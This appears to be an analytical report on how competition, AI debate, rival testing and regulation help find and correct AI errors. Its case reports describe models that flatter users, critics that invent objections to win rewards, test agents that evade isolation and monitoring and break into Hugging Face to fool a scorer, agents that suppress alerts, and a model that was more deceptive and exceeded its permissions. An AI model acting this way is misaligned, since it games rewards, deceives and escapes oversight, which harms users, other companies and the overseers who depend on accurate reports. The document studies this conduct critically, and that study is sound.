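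When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the first player of misreading the question. Letting the first player reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add nothing, but their critics had not trained against the judge and rarely made up objections. A right of reply may be worth including mainly when critics have learned to make up objections.

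### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what models learn when they compete for an audience that rewards whatever it likes, unlike the judge in a mathematics debate, who is supposed to reward correct answers. Two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For every task the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred.

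El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the winning versions. In a second method, which usually raised win rates a little more, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, another AI model checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training by the second method, with the relative change in brackets.

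| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |

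Even after the 189% increase, more than 95% of Qwen's posts contained no disinformation that the checks could find. Some of the errors were small. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80, when the news article had reported at least 78. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as well as more popular under both training methods. Everything else in the table got worse, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

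Real people partly shared the simulated audience's taste. They compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training, and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. They may have done so for reasons other than false claims. Training raised Llama's win rate with the simulated customers by 5.9 percentage points, but raised the share of misleading pitches by only 0.3 points. Even if all the additional misleading pitches had won, they would have raised the win rate by less than 0.2 points, since about half would have won anyway. Unless the checks missed most of the false claims, nearly all of the advantage came from something else, such as livelier writing.

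Dishonesty therefore looks more like a by-product of learning to please than the reason the models won. It may still do harm when a company sends millions of messages, and stronger competition could make it more common. But El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so they can't tell how much of the change came from competing for approval rather than from additional training of any kind. A useful comparison would train the same models for an audience that checks each pitch against the product description.

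Bennett and colleagues found the same mechanism in New York's garages, where customers wanted a pass more than an accurate test. El and Zou's simulated audience saw only the messages, so a seller lost nothing by making up the claim that a watch had a silicone case.

### How much is a second AI opinion worth?

One way to check an AI model is to ask another company's model the same question, but the two may tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

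Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025 with a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer. The best models from two leading companies may therefore be less independent of each other than two mediocre models.

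Random guessing is a rather low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People taking the same exam would also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. The shared errors still matter to anyone who treats agreement between AI systems as confirmation.

Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, and a doctor trusts an answer only when both give it. If their errors were independent, about 2% of the answers she trusted would be wrong. If the models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err, the figure is 3.6%. If they also tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong 12% of the time rather than 4%, it rises to 9%. Requiring agreement still more than halves the error rate of a single model, but the remaining rate is over four times what she would expect if she assumed independence.

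Shared mistakes also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because wrong answers were marked right wherever the grading model had made the same mistake. The grades also understated the accuracy of models better than the grader. A weak evaluator could therefore miss the flaws of a system that shares its mistakes and penalise one that doesn't.

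Mixing models can still help. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven AI judges and instructed some to hold a true belief about the subject and others a false one. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussing a debate did not improve their accuracy. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five models made by three companies, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, which may explain part of the difference.

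### AI agents as buyers and employers

AI systems can also compete on behalf of buyers and sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft, in which some AI agents represent customers and others represent businesses. The customers' agents search for suppliers, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and then pay. Because the researchers invented the customers and businesses, they can measure how much the customers gain and compare it with what ideal agents would achieve.

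A good offer can lose in such a market even if every agent is trying to help its owner. Suppose a family's agent needs a plumber and accepts the first adequate quote. A cheaper and better plumber who replies ten seconds later gets no work, and businesses learn to answer quickly rather than offer better service. El and Zou's sales contests can't show whether better offers win, because buyers always chose between two pitches for the same product.

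Correlated errors can also be a problem in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used an AI model to rank the same applicants for the same kind of job, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview from any of the 20 firms. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Many of them may have suited the job badly, so the gap doesn't measure error. But if one model misjudges an applicant, another firm is less likely to see her strengths than if the models' errors were independent, even though the firms compete for staff and choose their software separately.

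### Rewards and instructions

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but rewarded it for making the judge reject them. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way as a critic with openly adversarial instructions.

Rewards could also override bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the first player to give wrong answers, it complied at first but then learned to ignore the instruction, reaching about the same peak accuracy as usual. This was a fairly mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one given a misleading prompt. In El and Zou's experiments, rewards overrode good instructions. The models were told to be truthful, but their audience did not check what they said. The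 reward may therefore be a better guide to how AI competitors will behave than the rules of the contest.

Rewarding a system for winning a judge's approval rewards accuracy only as far as the judge can recognise it. A critic can help the judge notice more, as it did in the mathematics training, where both players were copies of one model. Giving the copies opposite rewards was enough to make one look for the other's mistakes, but it could not expose an error that neither copy could detect. Catching that kind of error requires a rival that doesn't miss the same things, or a test that doesn't depend on any model's opinion, such as running the dam's program with the sensor unplugged.

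## Case reports of how errors at AI developers were found and corrected

A developer about to release a new model usually has to infer the model's mistakes from complaints, odd test results or damage, because there is no answer key like the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have published several accounts of how mistakes were found this way.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

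On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it agree with users far too readily. The model flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was that the company had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the part of training that had limited flattery.

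Before the release, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the model.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early use and feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, mainly because OpenAI still had the old version to switch back to. But it could not take back the advice the model had already given, and ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

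Rewarding a model for pleasing its audience did harm here, as it did in El and Zou's simulated contests. The user trial may have correctly measured which version people preferred, but it could not show whether that version was good for them. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block future releases over bad behaviour even when user trials go well.

Users seem to have corrected OpenAI through what Hirschman called voice, since the company's account describes feedback, not customers leaving for a rival. Outside criticism may also have improved the explanation. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller one that followed on 2 May (Willison 2025).

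### Two rivals test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with harmful requests or had the skills to undermine safety tests. The researchers switched off some safeguards, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter these problems.

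Neither company found a seriously misaligned model, meaning one whose behaviour departs badly from what its developer intends. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic's Claude models were more cautious but regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

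A rival is a promising tester because it has its own methods and a reason to look hard for flaws. But Anthropic and OpenAI each needed the other's permission for special access, and the models they tested were already in public use. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's access after a dispute over terms of use.

It is also hard to tell whether the tests led to any corrections. OpenAI (2025) noted that GPT-5, which it had launched in the meantime, was much less prone to flattery. The company had been working on that problem since April, so it might have made the same progress without Anthropic's help.

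### Eight weeks before anyone joined up the signs

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The tests used AI agents, copies of a model that each work through a task on their own. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

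The table follows the account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online | The leaders of the July response did not learn of the message board |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | Security staff repaired the system, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed |
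| 16 July | Hugging Face had found an intruder in its systems | It announced the breach publicly |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | It told Hugging Face and went public the next day |

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting to understand what its agents had done. Somebody noticed early, but the people who could act on it did not hear about it. The system repair in early July fixed the outage but not its cause, and by 8 July the agents had built another message board.

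OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring before making it.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own AI. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI discovered the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login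 details and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

It helped that the two companies were run separately, because each kept its own records and one did not depend on the other's monitoring. Hugging Face's independence mattered more here than any competition between them. The Record reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 events from the attack, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work.

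### An investigation on the developer's terms

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

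METR found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool OpenAI's automatic scorer. Many media accounts said they had broken in to steal the answers to their tests, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted method.

Hundreds of agents therefore acted for days on a false belief. When they talked to one another, they spread the belief instead of correcting it, perhaps partly because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined in. A few refused to take part. One stopped because it had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead.

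OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine. The agreed questions left out the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. The company could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it had considered whether a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some editing decisions.

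METR had more freedom than the auditors whom Gujarat's polluting plants chose and paid. OpenAI was not paying METR, and METR could publish the restrictions placed on it. METR also got better evidence by objecting. OpenAI supplied records of about 285 agents for the first two visits. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and METR substantially revised its report.

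Those records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. In one case it summarised an act without making clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. A model from another developer might have helped, although Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes.

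### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and it has let METR review some of them with access to confidential material. One part of its February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk might still have been low.

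The reviews led to revisions. In May, METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the 11 February version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and by 3 March Anthropic had sent METR a revised version.

Three weeks is quick for this kind of correction, but Anthropic was revising a document, and the reviews do not show that it trained a model differently or delayed a release because of them. Confidential access lets METR judge an argument more fairly because it sees what Anthropic withholds from the public, but people who read only the public version cannot check METR's judgement against the same evidence.

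Anthropic has disclosed failures of its own. The headings in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August 2026 report, include unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet.

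### California goes to court

METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it, but a court can order a company to hand over evidence. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena. He sued the company on 16 November. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public, and alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

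OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. It had made many of those changes before California sued, so the lawsuit did not cause them. The suit may matter more for the information it reveals. Bonta says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how a group of 15 states has also demanded more openness.

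Lawsuits could also make companies less open. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's admissions against it, including one from October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A company that expects its reports to be cited in lawsuits has a reason to publish fewer of them, unless the law requires it to publish them.

### Pausing while a rival carries on

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause mainly to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have a "critical" level of hacking ability. The pause lasted two weeks for the latest models intended for release, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

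OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. When the most serious kind of alert comes in, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The new arrangements were soon tested. On 20 September, a model that should have been offline during training reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That was much faster than the earlier eight weeks, but if the alert was of the most serious kind, stopping the run took about five times as long as the new rule allowed. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

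A week later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes exceeded its permissions, and did not always disclose its actions accurately. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

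OpenAI's own staff found these faults before the public could use the model, when they were easiest to correct. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found a similar problem in an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, which was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI has not indicated whether that finding influenced its decision to shelve the newer model. The Wall Street Journal considered it rare for a major developer to shelve a model on safety grounds, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

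### Did rivalry speed anything up?

OpenAI's August pause is a small test of whether competition makes caution impossible. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Both companies were preparing to go public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes, so a delay could have been costly. OpenAI still paused, but only some of its work and only for a short time. In September, the heads of both companies joined a call for the whole industry to slow down, perhaps because neither wanted to do so alone.

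Competition for staff may have pushed OpenAI towards caution. Several people who had led its work on safety or ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. This is one outsider's opinion, and people leave jobs for many reasons. If he is right, employees who can easily find work elsewhere have some power over a company that its users lack, because they know what happens inside it. Freedman also thought market pressure would help determine how long the companies stayed cautious.

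The claim that rivalry hurried a release comes mostly from lawsuits. Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI rushed the original launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarises seven private suits alleging that OpenAI ignored internal warnings that the model was dangerously flattering. The courts have yet to test these accusations. But OpenAI has admitted that it set aside its testers' doubts about the April 2025 update, so it is at least plausible that staff had given earlier warnings and been ignored.

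Rivals did little to correct errors in any of these cases. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, but the two companies had agreed to it. The corrections whose cause is clear came from users who complained, a company that had suffered a break-in, or OpenAI's own staff and monitors.

### Errors that nobody reports

Most of the incidents above happened at OpenAI, which may mean that it made more mistakes, published more of them or attracted more attention. Suppose one developer has 50 incidents and reports 40, while another has 100, notices 20 and reports 10. The second reports a quarter as many incidents as the first, although it had twice as many. Bonta counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and OpenAI has warned that it may discover more as it reviews what its newer models did during testing.

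The companies also wrote much of the record themselves. Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents, and contains less technical evidence than the report Hugging Face published a month earlier. The delays in these cases probably understate how long correction takes, because they don't include errors that nobody has found yet. If OpenAI's agents had never broken into another company, outsiders might not have heard about the message board.

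## What the arguments imply for who builds and checks powerful AI

### One Western project or several

Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading Western developers into a single project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked how a merger would affect racing between developers, the concentration of power, and the risk of the technology being stolen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

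Developers who fear losing to a rival have a reason to skimp on safety, and merging the West's AI projects would remove the Western rivals. The benefit might be modest, because regulation could also slow the race, and companies sometimes compete to look responsible by publishing safety research or scrutinising one another's systems. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooling the West's computing power lengthened the American lead from six months to twelve, the merged project could spend nine months on safety and still finish first. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a bigger organisation would probably be more bureaucratic. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause development.

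A single project would have fewer security systems for a thief to break into, and it could expect government help defending them. But it would also attract more determined thieves, and if it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it might have more staff and buildings to protect.

The clearest drawback of merging Western AI developers into a single project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. With no Western competitor, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else might have access only to weaker ones. A small group might use the project to seize permanent control, perhaps by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them. The government could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but it could later drop that rule.

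Forethought's best guess is that this last risk makes centralising do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain. Hadshar and Davidson would change their minds if security were possible only with a single project, or if regulation could not restrain a race between companies. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10% chance of causing catastrophe, which is lower than many estimates. Someone who puts the chance at 50% could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project.

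*These Parchment Barriers*, by Dean Ball, gives a reason to take the risk of concentrated power seriously. Ball, who runs a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, points out that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate with them. AI may soon do much of the work of all three. A government could then ignore public complaints without losing anything it needed, and open challenge would become much less effective.

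Others hope for an international agreement. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a future in which countries agree on limits to AI development, enforce them by checking the hardware, and decide democratically what values the most powerful systems should have. He put the odds at roughly 25% to 30%. Such an agreement would not have to limit development to a single developer, since inspectors could check several.

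### Adding up the risk of a fatal mistake

Rivals can expose each other's mistakes, but each additional rival also raises the chance of a mistake that nobody survives. Suppose a single project without rivals runs a 2% risk of such a mistake. Five independent projects would together be as safe only if scrutiny by rivals cut each project's risk by about four fifths, to 0.4%. Rivals did little to correct errors in the recent cases at AI developers, so counting on a reduction that large would be optimistic.

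The total risk is lower if the projects would all fail for the same reason. If all five rely on one safety method, and it has a 2% chance of being fatally flawed, having five projects instead of one adds little risk. But rivals who share a flaw are unlikely to point it out, and different companies' models already tend to make the same mistakes.

A single project also risks an irreversible error, because its leaders could lock in their own power. The choice between one project and several therefore depends on whether a fatal accident or a permanent seizure of power is more likely. Nobody has good evidence on that, and the accident has no historical precedent.

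It may be possible to reduce both risks. Forethought suggests letting several projects continue but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable system. It also suggests limiting a single project to the initial training and safety testing of models, which private companies would then adapt and sell. Both designs centralize control where a mistake might be irreversible and leave competition to correct smaller mistakes. Forethought argues that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, though someone would also need to check the central body.

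### The case for many AIs

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, wants control of powerful AI to be spread much more widely. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues that several competing companies are much safer than one, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make a monopoly even less likely. He would like people to use each developer's AI to check the others'.

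Naam compares AI to the printing press, not to nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Naam thinks the pope was protecting his own institution. Naam expects wide access to AI to help people defend their own computers, though he admits that break-ins will probably get worse in the near term because attackers adapt quickly.

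Naam told the interviewers that he would reconsider if he became convinced that a single model, acting alone, had a real chance of wiping out humanity. So he and the advocates of central control disagree mainly about what a single model could do. The history of printing and of planned economies supports his position if no model can do irreversible harm, but it is a poor guide if one can, because a society could still respond to a harmful pamphlet after printing it.

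In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want central control and asks them for extremely strong evidence, not just hypothetical cases. This is reasonable for most restrictions, since authorities have often exaggerated dangers to protect themselves. It is much less reasonable for restrictions meant to prevent extinction, because the strongest evidence would arrive too late to use. A fairer standard might accept warning signs as evidence, such as agents escaping their restrictions, and demand less proof for a temporary limit than for a permanent one. A commenter on the post doubted that diversity is good in itself and asked Naam to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

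His case is also stronger for competing companies than for open weights. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of ChatGPT within days because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Developers could keep many of the benefits of open models by publishing the weights only after a period of supervised use, although the delay would leave some defenders with weaker tools.

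The economist Kaushik Basu extends the argument to countries. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, he observes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and that restraint took hold only after others acquired them. He thinks the same logic may apply to AI, though he also wants the United States and China to seek an agreement. But fear of retaliation can deter only deliberate use, not accidents, and each additional country that builds dangerous AI is another place where an accident could happen.

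### When users can't easily leave

Competition disciplines AI companies only if dissatisfied users can switch. According to his interviewers, Naam thinks switching between models can stay nearly effortless. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, worries about the personal agents that companies now build on those models to buy things, send emails and make reservations for users. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, he argues that an agent becomes much harder to leave than a chatbot once it has information about a person's preferences and access to her bank, calendar and email.

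The two views are compatible. A woman may be able to replace the model behind her agent in a minute, yet need weeks to teach another company's agent which flights she will tolerate and which bills she disputes. If switching would take $300 worth of her time, the company can let her agent get up to $300 worse before she has a reason to leave. Even then she may not notice, because an agent that steers her towards shops that pay the company a commission can still find her good shoes.

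Companies can make leaving even harder by bundling. Google offers its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. Von Thun also accuses the large firms of restricting rivals' access to these platforms and buying possible challengers. He admits the market is still competitive, so his argument is a forecast.

He wants governments to stop companies from favouring their own agents, make services work together so that people can switch easily, and require agents to act in their users' interests. If the woman could take her agent's records with her, switching might cost $20 instead of $300. But she still would not know which agent is honest, so she would need somebody to test them.

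### Separating deliberation from competition

Competition can also affect how people reason and what they come to want. Paul Christiano, who co-proposed AI debate, distinguishes competition from deliberation. By deliberation he means working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that competition pushes people to adopt whichever ideas spread best and to delegate to whichever AI is available first, even when they would choose differently on reflection.

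Few people who are winning would agree to a pause in competition while everyone thinks. Christiano proposes that AI systems compete on people's behalf instead. If Alice and Bob disagree about how to use their resources, each could have a system that protects its owner and earns them money. Alice and Bob could then think and talk for years without falling behind, and later tell their systems how to use the gains.

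This works only if each system does what its owner intends and can shield that owner from the contest. Persuasion is a particular difficulty, because Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but Bob's system could win by talking Alice into a bad decision. Alice's system may also face a strange situation in which it can't tell what she would want. It would then have to ask her, and she would have to answer before she had finished thinking.

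Christiano worries that separating the two would remove a check on people's sanity. At present, communities that reason badly tend to lose influence to others with more accurate beliefs, as do careless people who keep making expensive mistakes. If AI systems protected everyone's share of resources, they could carry on indefinitely, spending a fortune on projects nobody really likes. He still favours the separation on balance, but suggests keeping some safer forms of competition, such as countries trying to attract residents by being good places to live.

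The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that good reasoning may have developed only because of competition. He said that habits of reasoning from the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to raise living standards. He thought that without that pressure, standards of reasoning could drift like fashions in clothing, since people often express beliefs to signal loyalty or intelligence. He saw signs of decline in current politics. Christiano answered that he knew of little evidence that such declines become permanent.

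They also guessed how much of the future's potential value bad deliberation might destroy. Dai thought the loss could easily exceed 50%. Christiano guessed about 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. He thought competitive pressure might halve the loss from easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his figures, competition would reduce the total loss by about five percentage points. These guesses have no data behind them, but they show that the two men disagree about how far people can recover from bad ideas without outside pressure.

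Dai's history is plausible, but competition between states can be very slow to correct errors. Lysenko kept his power over Soviet biology through the most intense years of rivalry with the United States. Competition did more to improve Soviet aircraft design, where failures showed quickly. It may therefore be a reasonable check on factual beliefs that soon harm their holders if wrong, but a poor one on beliefs about what a good future would be like.

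### Can good values compete?

Christiano's proposal assumes that an AI system can compete about equally well whatever its owner wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned this in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He distinguished two ways competition can go wrong. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement would help both, although they may struggle to reach one. But a side with what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which simply wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, has no reason to agree to slow down.

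Blume and Easley found that a patient trader can displace a more accurate one in a market by spending less, which suggests that even a modest difference in values could matter. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and their AI systems earn the same return. One spends 2% of her wealth each year on art, leisure and care for the sick, and the other reinvests everything. After 35 years she has about half as much as he does, and after a century about 13%. She has made no mistake, and copying him would mean giving up the things she wanted the money for.

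To prevent this, one or more governments would have to limit growth or forbid people to create AI systems with such values. Carlsmith finds that frightening too, because so much control could lead to tyranny or stagnation, but he still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control. He thinks a world of unrestricted competition might still have some value, since successful competitors might need intelligence and perhaps consciousness. A commenter on the talk estimated that there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so that leaving such rivals alone would lose about 20% of the future's value.

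This is very speculative, and Carlsmith was talking about the distant future, but one of his points applies sooner. Liberal societies seem to have done well over the past century, but against only a few of the possible ways to organise a state. Other systems might compete better and treat people worse. That is a good reason not to rely on competition alone to protect what we value. If people want an AI developer to respect privacy even when doing so loses customers, they need a way to challenge the developer outside the market.

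### What people need in order to challenge a developer

Cohen and Suzor (2024) ask what would make such challenges effective in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have experimented with public consultation, but companies generally decide which questions to ask and whether to follow the answers. Cohen and Suzor argue that the public needs the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent sources of information.

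Organising matters for people challenging automated decisions because most appeals handle one person's complaint at a time. In Australia, the government's "robodebt" scheme used faulty calculations to demand money from people who had received welfare payments. Individual complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, group lawsuits and official inquiries together exposed its errors. Victims of Britain's Horizon software had a much harder time because they each argued alone for years. Cohen and Suzor want groups to have a formal right to help write the rules as well as complain about the results.

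Separation of powers here means that several people, each partly independent, can check one another. For example, a drug company might require its chief executive to sign any decision to overrule an adverse finding by the quality control manager. The manager still couldn't stop the drug alone, but the signature would prevent the chief executive from later denying that he knew about the finding.

Formal power to intervene may not be enough. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors objected and staff threatened to resign. Altman soon returned, and most of the board left. Cohen and Suzor think the board failed to give clear and persuasive reasons. The case suggests that a checker with the formal power to force a change also needs to convince the people who would have to carry it out.

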